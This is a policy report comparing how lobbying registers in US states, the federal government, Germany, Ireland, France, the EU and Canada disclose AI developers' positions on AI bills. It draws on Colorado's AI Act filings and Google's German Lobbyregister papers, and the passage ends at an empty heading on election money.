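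POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the amounts Stan gives add up to only $4.4 million. This gap is larger than the growth from one quarter to the next. It may come from outside lobbying firms. A company with its own lobbyists must include outside firms' fees in its total, and those firms also report the fees as income, so adding up all the reports counts that money twice.

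Companies can also choose between two definitions of lobbying. Under the Act's definition, they leave out lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns, which urge the public to contact legislators. If they use the tax code's definition, they must include both. A developer fighting a California state bill could therefore report a higher federal total under the tax code's definition than a rival that did the same work but used the Act's.

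Estimates of spending on AI as a subject are even less precise. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Since each report gives only one total, an analyst has to decide how much of Microsoft's $60,000, for example, to treat as AI money. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes a count by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. The count is good evidence of widespread interest in AI, but it has the same problem, because some of those lobbyists may have spent very little time on it.

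The totals do not show what the companies wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes in the same article that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's total, endorsed California's SB 53 and praised the Massachusetts proposal. Its federal spending therefore should not all be counted as money against regulation, nor assumed to have gone on promoting safety bills. Some of the increase may have gone on its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses of its models.

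The mix of bills makes it harder to guess a company's positions from its report. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. A company could easily support some and oppose others in the same quarter, and report one spending total for all of them.

### Attempts to recover the missing positions

Political scientists have wanted this information for years, and some have tried to reconstruct it. The non-profit MapLight compiled it by hand, using organisations' websites, press releases and government records to record which of them supported or opposed bills in Congress. Its data are valuable because a person can check each position against something the organisation published. But they cover only selected bills and miss organisations that lobby without making their positions public.

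*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared MapLight's data with lobbying reports. Only 13.1 percent of MapLight's 194,479 pairs of an organisation and a bill matched a report of that organisation lobbying on that bill. The researchers conclude that most of the organisations in MapLight's data do not actively lobby. That probably explains part of the gap, but some organisations may have lobbied through associations, and matching names across two databases is error-prone.

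Another approach is to infer an organisation's politics from its campaign donations. Kim and colleagues compared a widely used set of donation scores with scores they derived from bill positions, for the 218 organisations that appeared in both. The correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so an organisation's donations are a poor guide to what it lobbies for.

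Their own method starts with the lobbying reports filed between 2009 and 2022, in which some filers volunteer a position in the specific issues field. The researchers selected entries that named a bill and contained a word that suggested a position, such as "endorse", "defeat" or "watch", and had the language model GPT-4 sort them into support, oppose, amend or monitor. Entries that were too vague went into a separate category called "mention". This produced 82,421 positions, just over half of them "monitor".

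GPT-4's labels matched those of human readers on 97 percent of 391 test entries, but the researchers had kept only entries on which two people had independently chosen the same label, so the test left out the difficult cases. In a tougher check of 1,182 positions that MapLight had also recorded, the two sources agreed 91 percent of the time.

For organisations that gave no clear position, the researchers used a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections. They linked organisations to the bills they lobbied on and the lobbyists they hired, and legislators to the bills they sponsored and to lobbyists who had once worked with them. They trained the model on GPT-4's labels and MapLight's data. If two organisations usually lobby in similar ways and one is known to support a bill, the model predicts that the other probably does too.

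This second stage was right 78.5 percent of the time in testing. It did worst on opposition, with an F1 score of 64 out of 100, against 79 for support. For opposition, the F1 score combines the share of the model's "oppose" labels that were correct with the share of true opponents it found. The researchers kept only predictions the model gave a probability above 0.9, which should have removed many of the errors. That left 196,683 inferred positions, for a total of 279,104 across both stages.

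In the dataset, opposition to bills that presidents vetoed rose sharply after the bills passed a floor vote, perhaps because opponents saw a last chance to stop them. Quarterly reports due 20 days after the quarter ends are badly suited to disclosing such late opposition.

It is much less useful for holding a particular AI developer to account. The data end in 2022, so they contain no positions on the AI Labeling Act or any later bill. They would be easy enough to update, but the network's central assumption would be risky for this industry. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and lobby on many of the same subjects, yet they took opposite sides in Massachusetts. A model that treated them as alike could wrongly assign one company's position to the other.

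The categories are also too coarse. The network was poor at identifying organisations that wanted amendments, so the researchers merged "amend" and "monitor" into one label, "engage", which accounts for about two-thirds of the final dataset. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California for large changes to SB 1047. If that had been a federal bill and Anthropic's filings had been vague, the network could at best have labelled the company "engage", the same label it would give a company that had only followed the bill's progress.

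## State registers that record support or opposition

Researchers have to infer most federal lobbying positions, but some US states require lobbyists to report their positions. Colorado has one of the more detailed rules. When Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon lobbied on the state's AI Act in 2024, all four filed "amending", and Meta and Amazon also filed "monitoring". These labels show that the companies were following the bill and wanted changes, but don't specify the changes.

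### Colorado's rule

In Colorado, professional lobbyists must list by the 15th of each month the bills they worked on in the previous month and say whether the client is supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring each one. Professional lobbyists include anyone a client pays to lobby, whether at an outside firm or on the client's own staff. Colorado has no equivalent of the federal test that exempts people who spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. The Colorado rules appear in the Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government*, an unofficial copy of the statute from about 2019.

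While the legislature is in session, they must also report within 72 hours when they take on a new bill or a client changes position. The state must put electronic filings online within 24 hours. These deadlines are useful because bills can move quickly. The AI Act passed 28 days after its introduction, so a report on the federal timetable would have come more than two months after the final vote.

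Each lobbyist must add that the position is accurate only on the filing date and is not binding, so clients can change their minds after an amendment without having misled anyone. A late report costs $20 for each of the first ten business days and $50 a day after that. Wilfully filing a materially false statement is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to twelve months in jail, or both. Prosecutors could probably prove that "supporting" was a lie if they had emails from the lobbyist urging senators to kill the bill. Proving that "amending" was false would be much harder, since nearly every lobbyist has some change to suggest.

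### Other states

In Wisconsin, the organisation that employs a lobbyist, called the principal, has 15 days from its first lobbying communication on a bill to report it, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Reporting Requirements Once an Organization is Registered as a Lobbying Principal* (2016). An employee with other duties counts as a lobbyist only after making lobbying communications on at least five days in a reporting period, according to the commission's *Report Activity*. The principal must also estimate the share of its lobbying time spent on any bill that takes up 10 percent or more of that time, under a section of the statute published by the Wisconsin Legislature. Readers can therefore tell whether a bill occupied half of a company's lobbying time or was barely mentioned by its lobbyists, which they cannot do with a federal report.

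It is less clear whether Wisconsin requires lobbyists to state a position. Reinvent Albany cites the state's user guide as requiring them to list one and upload supporting documents, such as memos. But the basic reporting duty, as printed in Justia's *Identification of legislative and administrative proposals and topics* (2023), covers bills, budget subjects and proposed rules, and the Ethics Commission decides how lobbyists report them. The position and upload requirements therefore probably come from the commission's filing system, in which case the commission could drop them without a vote of the legislature.

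According to Reinvent Albany, Nebraska lobbyists show support or opposition on a statement of activity, and Montana's reports show whether the lobbying was for, against or to modify an official action. Massachusetts also collects positions. *CHORUS*, a dataset of positions on state bills (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024), includes it among eight states with fairly transparent lobbying disclosure laws. The last column below gives the share of lobbying positions that the dataset classes as neutral, meaning anything other than support or opposition.

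| State | How it collects positions | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Lobbyists choose from four labels every month, and report changes within 72 hours during a session | 57.5% |
| Massachusetts | Lobbying reports | 44.3% |
| Montana | Lobbying reports: support, opposition or modification | 32.8% |
| Nebraska | Lobbyists' statements of activity: support or opposition | 26.3% |
| Wisconsin | Principals' reports, due 15 days after the first communication on a bill | 26.3% |
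| California | Letters to the legislature, which committee staff list in bill analyses | Not in the dataset |

A single "support" or "oppose" label for a whole bill is not very useful when the bill covers many subjects. The Massachusetts AI safety rules are part of an economic development package, so a developer that filed "oppose" could be objecting to the AI reviews or to something unrelated. Idaho and Wisconsin have partly solved this problem for spending bills. Reinvent Albany reports that Idaho lobbyists must identify which items in an appropriation bill they lobbied on, and Wisconsin principals report budget lobbying by subject.

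California relies on letters, which can include a company's reasons and proposed wording, but companies don't have to send them. California's lists don't show, for example, what Google or Meta wanted from SB 53. In Colorado, any professional lobbyist they had paid to work on such a bill would have had to choose a label. California also depends on legislative staff to keep the lists up to date, and staff did not always do so for SB 53.

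### What companies filed on Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, known as the AI Act, was meant to protect people from biased AI decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and insurance. It would have required AI developers and large businesses that use AI to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish detailed disclosures. It is a consumer protection law, unlike the safety legislation California debated, but it affected many of the same companies.

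FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the lobbyists' filings on the bill. Each lobbyist and each firm has a separate row, so Google has four. The table groups these rows by client.

| Client | Position filed |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Salesforce | Amending |
| Meta | Amending (one lobbyist); monitoring (an outside firm and four lobbyists) |
| Amazon | Amending (one lobbyist); monitoring (one lobbyist and an outside firm) |
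| TechNet, Colorado Technology Association | Amending |
| Consumer Technology Association, US Chamber of Commerce | Opposing |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposing, from a week after the governor signed the bill |
| Consumer Reports | Supporting |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | No entry |

The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed "amending" too. A civil liberties group and Google probably did not want all the same changes, but a reader cannot tell which of them wanted a stricter law. "Opposing" is ambiguous in the same way. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, both started out opposed, probably for different reasons.

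The dates are more informative. On 4 May 2024 a House committee adopted two amendments, and by 6 May Tesla, the insurer Cigna and the AFL-CIO had all switched to "monitoring". The amendments may have satisfied them, or they may have decided that the bill would pass anyway. A reporter who saw the filings that week would have known whom to ask about the switch, which is an advantage over a federal report that comes out in July.

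Some entries are hard to interpret. One AFL-CIO lobbyist left three positions open at once, "opposing", "amending" and "monitoring", until 30 June. An Amazon lobbyist's entry starts on 1 March, nearly six weeks before the bill's introduction. Meta's and Amazon's mixed labels might reflect a division of labour, with one lobbyist negotiating over the text while the others monitored it, but careless filing would produce the same labels. The Computer & Communications Industry Association may have filed late or started a campaign to change the new law.

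The bill passed even though Consumer Reports was the only client to file in support, so the number of clients filing on each side is a poor guide to how legislators will vote.

Readers of Colorado's register can't tell whether the companies missing from it left the lobbying to a trade association, because associations don't have to name their members or donors. xAI evidently did object to the law, since it later sued to overturn it. In April 2026 the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement because of the lawsuit, which the US Justice Department had joined, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

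### How the legislature delayed and replaced the AI Act

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's AI Act, tried to rewrite it in spring 2025. Amazon registered its position on that bill as "amending", and a Senate committee killed the bill a week after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Rodriguez tried again in August at a six-day special session. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape the new bill, according to an Axios Denver count based on state records and quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

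Business Law Today calls this a "lobbying tsunami". Jesse Paul, a Colorado reporter interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, was struck less by the number of lobbyists than by how personally companies such as Google and Amazon took the issue.

Rodriguez's bill began as a thirteen-page replacement for the AI Act, but the final version only delayed the Act until 30 June 2026. Organisations that supported that change and those that opposed it could both truthfully have filed their position as "amending".

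In 2026 most of the bargaining took place before legislators introduced a bill. Governor Jared Polis convened a task force, whose meetings were not fully public, and it released a draft in March. Colorado Newsline describes the bill that followed as "virtually identical" to the draft, except that it gave companies up to 60 days to fix an alleged violation instead of 90. The right to fix violations would expire in 2030. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

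Lobbyists therefore had less than two weeks to file a position on a numbered bill. Colorado's definition of lobbying covers the drafting of legislation, but before a bill has a number, a lobbyist has to report only the nature of the legislation. Lobbyists do not have to correct an earlier report once they learn the number. The definition is also limited to communications with certain officials, such as the governor and legislators. A company that made its case to a task force member from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, for example, would probably have had nothing to report.

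### Thirteen million positions

CHORUS shows how lobbyists have used these registers. It contains about 13 million positions on bills in 17 states, mostly from 1997 to 2022. Hall and colleagues collected the positions from lobbying reports in eight states and from hearing records, such as witness lists and committee minutes, in 11 states. Two states provided both.

The researchers wrote programs to copy most of the records from state websites, then matched different spellings of the same organisation's name. In Massachusetts this reduced 4,371 names to about 2,670. They kept correcting the lobbying data until a random sample of 100 bills or documents from each state contained no errors. For the messier hearing records they usually stopped at 95 percent accuracy. These checks show that the researchers copied the records correctly, not whether lobbyists filled them in honestly.

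Of the 13 million positions, only about 3.5 million come from lobbying reports. Hearing records from Arizona and Illinois supply nearly 9 million, and one Illinois bill drew nearly 90,000. Many people who testify at hearings speak for themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how much is known about organised lobbying.

Lobbyists take neutral positions much more often in their reports than witnesses do at hearings. In Colorado the neutral share is 57.5 percent in lobbying reports and 7.3 percent at hearings, and in Montana it is 32.8 percent and 9.3 percent. Hall and colleagues suggest that organisations prefer to negotiate over wording in private, and that a neutral filing helps them hide their real views. Another likely reason is that few people bother to testify about a bill they have no opinion on. Colorado's neutral category probably also includes "amending", in which case much of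 the 57.5 percent came from clients that openly wanted changes.

In all eight states, lobbyists declared opposition to bills more often than support, by nearly two to one overall. That gap would be hard to explain if companies generally used neutral labels to avoid being seen as opponents. They may still do so on bills where opposition would embarrass them, which could well include a bill to prevent AI catastrophes.

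The researchers also applied a statistical model to the data to find coalitions of organisations that tend to take the same side on the same bills. These coalitions often matched industries, but with important exceptions, so a company's industry is an imperfect guide to its position. The model excludes neutral filings. It also counts "support with amendments" as plain support, which would misrepresent a letter like Anthropic's first one on SB 1047.

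Brown University runs a free website where anyone can search the data, according to the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society's *New website allows users to track lobbying influence across 17 states*. But most of the data stop before the recent wave of AI bills, and neither California nor New York, where a position-disclosure bill is pending, is among the 17 states.

### What it costs

Colorado's lobbyists filed about 1.6 million positions between 2003 and 2023, so a state can run such a system on a large scale. Adding to it has also been cheap. The Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Transparency Act* (2019), which introduced the 72-hour updates, gave the department that runs the register $38,160 for computer work.

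A later cost estimate is higher but still modest. In 2026 legislators passed Senate Bill 147, which would have made lobbyists for state agencies, the courts and the governor disclose their positions. Private lobbyists already had to do this, but state departments only had to name the bills they lobbied on. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-147* (2026) estimated a one-off cost of $91,000 for about 700 hours of programming, with very little extra work for the agencies. The governor's office estimated $369,516 in the first year and $275,616 a year after that. Most of the difference came from the office's assumption that all of the governor's staff would have to track the time they spent on legislation, which is unrelated to stating a position.

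Both official figures are for changes to an existing electronic register, so a state that had to build one would pay more. They also leave out private lobbyists' costs, which should be small for a large AI developer, since its lobbyists must already know what it wants. A 72-hour deadline might be harder for a small charity with one part-time lobbyist.

Polis vetoed the bill in May 2026. In his veto letter, quoted in Klamann's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes lobbying transparency bill*, he argued that having to take formal positions early would impede future governors' "independent decision making". A private client in Colorado can file "monitoring" until it makes up its mind, and nothing it files is binding. This weakens a similar complaint that companies could make about having to commit themselves before they have read the amendments.

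Representative Meg Froelich, a sponsor of the bill, said the governor's team pulled legislators out of committee rooms to change their votes, and that she wanted "a heads-up" if his office was going to fight a bill. Only six of Colorado's 100 legislators voted against the proposal, and its sponsors expect colleagues to bring it back in 2027.

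## Rules and records that publish the request itself

Germany goes further than Colorado's labels by requiring lobbyists to publish the main papers they send to officials. The disclosures vary widely in detail. Google uploaded a message asking for the deletion of one numbered article from a proposed EU law. OpenAI has described its aim for the EU's AI Act in the same general sentence since 2024, and its August 2026 entry lists no papers.

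### What German law requires

Germany opened its lobbying register, the Lobbyregister, in January 2022. A reform bill printed by the Bundestag (2023), the lower house of parliament, aimed to make the entries more informative by requiring lobbyists to name the laws they wanted to influence and upload the related papers. The changes took effect on 1 March 2024, and the duties appear in the Bundestag's *Konsolidierte Fassung des Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)* (2024), a consolidated text of the Act.

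Lobbyists must name each German or EU law that they contact German officials about, including planned laws and laws they only hope for. The duty therefore applies even before a bill exists. If Anthropic had given German officials something like the draft bill that leaked in the United States, it would have had to name the proposed law.

Lobbyists must also upload their "fundamental" opinions and expert reports on these projects. The Act describes these as papers containing the main arguments or positions, and lobbyists must upload them even if they have only one official recipient. The lobbyist removes personal names but gives the date and the type of recipient, such as a particular ministry or members of the Bundestag. The papers stay public for eight years after they leave the current entry.

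The German Act covers contacts with ministry officials down to heads of section, who do much of the detailed work on legislation. Unlike the American law, it would therefore usually cover a developer's note to the official drafting a technical rule.

Before the reform passed, Bitkom (2023), a digital industry association whose members now include Google, Meta and OpenAI, objected that nobody could tell which papers counted as fundamental. The final Act's definition helps, but each company still decides which of its arguments are the main ones. Bitkom preferred an online consultation tool that would record submissions automatically. Until one existed, it wanted ministries and the Bundestag to list the submissions they had received in the explanatory notes to each bill. Officials would know what they had received, but the public would not see the list until the bill was written.

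The Allianz für Lobbytransparenz (2023), a coalition that includes Transparency International's German branch and several industry associations, warned that lobbyists might switch to other forms of communication, or might bury the useful papers by uploading everything they wrote. AI developers have not flooded the register so far. It is much harder to find out whether they now make more requests by phone, since a phone call leaves nothing to upload.

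Some written requests are exempt too. A company does not have to register its answers to an official's direct and individual request for facts, data or expertise. This is a large exception because officials depend on AI developers for technical knowledge. For example, a ministry might ask a developer how long a safety test takes and receive an argument for testing less often along with the answer. Lobbyists also don't have to upload papers that a formal consultation has already published, but readers lose little because those papers are already public.

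The Act has no general exemption for trade secrets. A lobbyist can apply to keep required information out of the public register only if publication would expose someone to crimes such as assault or threats. A developer therefore has good reason to leave details of unreleased models out of its position papers or to discuss them in person.

Filing false, incomplete or late information can bring a fine of up to €50,000 if done deliberately and up to €20,000 if done negligently. The larger fine is about 4 percent of the roughly €1.3 million Google reported spending on lobbying in Germany in 2025.

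### What OpenAI, Meta and Google filed

German ministers vote on EU laws, so companies lobby Berlin about them. The relevant subjects here are the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI; its code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act; and the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in 2025.

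| Company and subject | Aim stated in the register | Papers listed | Does the stated aim identify a clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI Act | "Innovative and competitive" regulation | None | No, and the direction is unclear too |
| Meta, AI Act | A pause in implementation and better coherence with other EU laws | 3 | No, but the direction is clear |
| Meta, German law implementing the AI Act | Minimal implementation, with the Federal Network Agency as regulator | None | Yes, the clause naming the regulator |
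| Google, code of practice | Workable duties that match the AI Act | 6 | No |
| Google, Digital Omnibus | Simpler and more consistent digital laws | 8 | No, but one of the papers does |

OpenAI's entire stated aim in the Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) is to establish "innovative and competitive AI regulation in Germany and Europe". Readers can't tell from this which clause OpenAI wanted to change. OpenAI used the same sentence in the Lobbyregister's *EU AI Act* (2024), before the arguments over the code of practice and the Omnibus. Its consultancy, GC Germany, then wrote in the Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025) that it supported OpenAI in this aim. GC Germany says it contacts members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry staff, but not what it asks them for.

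The missing papers do not prove that OpenAI broke the rules. It may have made its requests in conversation, sent only papers it did not consider fundamental, or relied on published consultations. Its German operation is also small, with reported lobbying spending of between €180,001 and €190,000 in 2025 and the equivalent of a quarter of one full-time employee. Its other project has a clearer aim, which is to support setting up an AI safety institute in Germany.

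Meta calls more directly for a pause in implementing the AI Act, so that the law does not stop future innovation in Europe, in the Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026). Readers can tell without the attached papers that Meta wants the Act's duties to take effect later. The Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) is vaguer. It records that Meta wants the Commission's code of practice, guidelines and transparency templates revised and harmonised, which could mean less testing, lighter copyright duties or simply the removal of duplicate forms.

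Google's work on the code of practice is the closest German counterpart to the American disputes over safety legislation. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), whose title refers to developing safety standards for AI models, describes the company's aim in general terms but lists six papers totaling 130 pages, one of them 102 pages. Google sent them to three ministries and to members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025, while outside experts were still drafting the code. A researcher could, with a lot of work, compare the papers with successive drafts of the code, which is impossible with an American LD-2 report.

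### Two Google papers

Google sent its clearest request on 1 April 2026 to the Chancellery, the digital ministry and members of the Bundestag. The Commission had proposed adding Article 88b to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Google, this article would have web users give or refuse consent to personalised services through their browser instead of on each site. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, sided with German trade associations that opposed the idea and wrote that "a deletion of § 88b is necessary" (in translation).

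The message shows exactly which clause Google wanted changed, and how. The request had not yet succeeded, since Google also complained that the German government had not taken this position in its talks with other member states. If the message had been public, a journalist could have asked the government about it the same day.

The same message is much less useful on AI. Google mentions only that it has attached its assessment of the second draft of a code of practice under Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency. The upload omits the attachment, so a reader would have to search for it among Google's other papers. A rule that requires companies to upload letters should also cover attachments, since they may contain most of the proposed wording.

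An earlier paper, Google's *Regulatorische Hürden und Wirtschaftliche Rahmenbedingungen*, is a letter to someone the company addresses by the informal "Du". Google asked for "targeted, smart adjustments" to the GDPR because data protection authorities disagreed about using publicly available data to train AI. It wanted the law to confirm "legitimate interests" as a basis for responsible innovation. The GDPR already uses that term, so a data protection lawyer would recognise the provision, but a general reader probably would not.

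Google was more precise elsewhere in the letter. It objected to an addition to section 128(2) of Germany's competition act when discussing public procurement, and it cited a specific paragraph on electricity charges. The difference may be innocent, since the Commission was still collecting evidence for the Omnibus and Google had no proposed article to criticise.

The letter also shows that removing a name doesn't fully hide the recipient's identity. Google mentions the recipient's expertise and seat on the Federal Network Agency's advisory board, which leaves a fairly short list of candidates. This may make officials who want frank advice uncomfortable, but the public arguably has a good reason to know whom a company is lobbying.

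### Waiting for the papers

German lobbyists must report most changes immediately, but they have until the end of the quarter to upload papers. Google legally took almost all of that time to upload the Article 88b message. On the morning of 30 June 2026, the Lobbyregister's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2026) listed five papers on the Omnibus. That afternoon, the Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2026) listed eight, including the message, which was 90 days old.

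Another paper seems to have missed the deadline. Google sent the digital ministry 36 pages on 16 August 2025, so the upload was due by 30 September. The Lobbyregister (2025) still listed only three papers on 23 October. The longer list in the Lobbyregister's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2025), which included the August paper, appeared on 27 October, more than two months after Google sent the paper. Google may have mistyped the date or at first decided that the paper was not fundamental.

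Such delays matter more for American state bills than for EU laws, which usually take a year or more to pass. Under the German deadline, a company could have proposed amendments to Colorado's AI Act the day the bill was introduced and published them after the governor signed it.

### Summaries and meeting records

Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015 requires lobbyists to file a return within 21 days of the end of each four-month period. They must name the officials they contacted, the subject, and the results they intended to secure. They do not have to publish their papers, but they must report conversations as well as letters. If Company A had phoned a minister to ask for 30 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, it would have had to report the intended result.

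The company writes the summary itself, so it might give a vague answer such as "to secure proportionate incident-reporting rules". How much the summary reveals therefore depends largely on whether the regulator, the Standards in Public Office Commission, accepts such answers. The Act also exempts some factual replies to officials, and lobbyists can ask the commission to delay publishing information that would seriously harm their business.

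France also requires lobbyists to state their objective, in an annual report to its High Authority for Transparency in Public Life. The report is due within three months of the end of the lobbyist's financial year, so a request made in January might not appear until March of the following year. Lobbyists identify the categories of officials they contacted, not the individuals. A reader may therefore learn that a developer wanted lighter duties for general-purpose models, but not which official it asked, and may learn this only after the decision has been made.

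The EU relies more on records of meetings. Companies in its Transparency Register list the EU proposals they follow or try to influence, but they do not have to state a position on them. The Commission has published its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists since 2014. In 2025 it extended the practice to managers and began requiring minutes. Minutes could disclose a request the company never wrote down, if the official taking them records more than the topic.

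Members of the European Parliament also publish their meetings. According to mpoftheweek, a website that collects these records, the member drafting a report on copyright and generative AI met many organisations on 1 September 2025, including Adobe, Amazon and Anthropic. The entry gives the date, the member's role, the file number and the attendees' names, but not what any of them requested. The organisations at such a large meeting probably wanted different things.

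Canada requires faster reporting but less detail. Lobbyists must report arranged conversations with senior officials by the 15th of the following month. They must name the official and the subject, but they don't have to state their position or what they requested.

### Comments to US agencies

The United States has no general rule requiring lobbying papers to be published, but the public can read many of the comments that companies send to federal agencies. An agency that proposes a regulation usually has to invite comments, and it posts most of them online.

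The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on the AI Action Plan, President Trump's national strategy for AI, by 15 March 2025. It received more than 10,000, an unusually large number, and published them in April, about three months before the plan came out.

OpenAI asked the federal government to relieve AI developers of state AI laws, and proposed voluntary cooperation between companies and federal officials on safety and security. Anthropic wanted the government to develop its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and greatly expand the power supply for AI. These requests are much clearer than a subject line in an LD-2 report. OpenAI's submission shows that it wanted preemption months before Congress voted on a moratorium on state AI laws, but it doesn't show which provisions of those laws OpenAI would have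 been willing to keep.

Companies know that the public will read these comments, and both developers published their own. The comments are good evidence of the policies a company was willing to defend openly, but weaker evidence of what its lobbyists said in meetings. A company can also leave out an embarrassing request. Comments provide little evidence of what companies requested on bills, since Congress has no equivalent duty to invite comments on bills or publish the letters its members receive.

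### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents that a company never meant to publish. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through such a request, including a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. When the article appeared in June 2023, the EU's member states and the European Parliament had already adopted their negotiating positions on the AI Act. Negotiators could still change the text, but the most open stage of the debate was over.

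The US Freedom of Information Act gives federal agencies 20 working days to respond to a request for records, although complicated requests often take months or years. Agencies can withhold trade secrets, confidential commercial information and some internal deliberations. A developer's description of an unreleased model would probably count as a trade secret or confidential commercial information, so an agency might release the developer's lobbying request but black out the technical reason for it.

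A larger gap is that the Act does not apply to Congress. If OpenAI sent a senator a letter proposing new wording for a federal safety bill, nobody could use the Act to obtain it from the senator's office. Someone who suspected that the letter existed could request a copy from a federal agency, but only if the agency had received one.

### Delay, gaps and vagueness compared

| System | Usual delay | What the public can read | Main gaps |
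|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Up to three months | The company's main papers | Spoken requests, answers to officials' questions, papers the company considers minor |
| Ireland | Up to nearly five months | A summary of the intended result | Vague summaries, some factual replies |
| France | Up to about 15 months | A summary of the objective | Names of officials, vague summaries |
| EU meeting records | Usually weeks | Participants and topic, sometimes minutes | Written requests, and spoken ones if the minutes are thin |
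| Canada | Two to six weeks | Participants and subject | Positions and requests, contacts in writing |
| US agency comments | Days to months | The full comment | Private requests, most lobbying of Congress |
| US freedom of information | Weeks to years | The document, perhaps with deletions | Congress, confidential business information |

The papers that companies upload in Germany are the best evidence of their requests because the companies wrote them to persuade officials, not to satisfy a regulator. Irish summaries are easier to write vaguely, but they cover phone calls, which German law largely misses. The two duties would work well together because readers could compare the summary with the papers. If a developer reported that it wanted "proportionate" rules, for example, readers could learn from its uploaded letter that it had asked for the deletion of an audit clause.

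## Influence that lobbying registers do not record

A company can influence a safety bill without lobbying on it in its own name. It can let a trade association lobby for it, pay for election campaigns or advertising, or fund a trip for the aides working on the bill. Some of these activities leave detailed public records, but they mostly cover money and rarely show what the funder wanted from a particular bill.

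### Trade associations

Three associations that represent large AI developers opposed New York's RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents Amazon, Google and Meta. Tech:NYC represents those three companies and Microsoft, and the AI Alliance represents Meta. But neither Meta nor Google appears to have taken a public position of its own on the bill.

An association lobbies in its own name and usually doesn't publish how its members reached a decision. Meta may have asked its associations to oppose the bill, gone along with their opposition, or argued against it and lost. The last is hard to believe, because Meta belonged to three associations that opposed the bill. But even if Meta strongly opposed it, readers can't tell whether the company objected to the 72-hour reporting deadline, the fines or the very idea of a state law. New York's pending position-disclosure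 bill would not help much, because the register would show "in opposition" next to the association's name. Federal reports sometimes name the members behind an association's lobbying, but not their positions.

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, and that tech groups were now pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. The American Innovators Network presents itself as a coalition of start-ups, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator lead it.

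Lobbying on two California bills about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, shows how little a register can reveal about associations. AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243 mainly required disclosures and a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) compared the state's lobbying reports with what the associations said about the bills.

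| Association | Reported lobbying, first half of 2025 | View of AB 1064 | View of SB 243 by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | Against | "Practical, targeted, and workable" |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Against | Clearer, but still had concerns |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Against | More reasonable than AB 1064 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |

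All four reported lobbying on both bills, so their reports did not show that they disagreed about SB 243. Lima-Strong learned of the veto requests from letters that Tech Policy Press had obtained. The reports for July to September, when the lobbying was probably most intense, were not yet public while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund the Chamber of Progress, but its praise for SB 243 doesn't show that any of them liked the bill.

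An association can also take a harder line than its members. Meta called California's SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it, although CCIA had opposed the bill. In Colorado, Google filed "amending" on the AI Act and CCIA filed "opposing", though only after the governor had signed it. This may be a deliberate division of labour that lets a company look moderate while its association tries to defeat the bill, or CCIA may have been following the members most hostile to the bills. A reader would need the association's internal records to know which.

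### Election money

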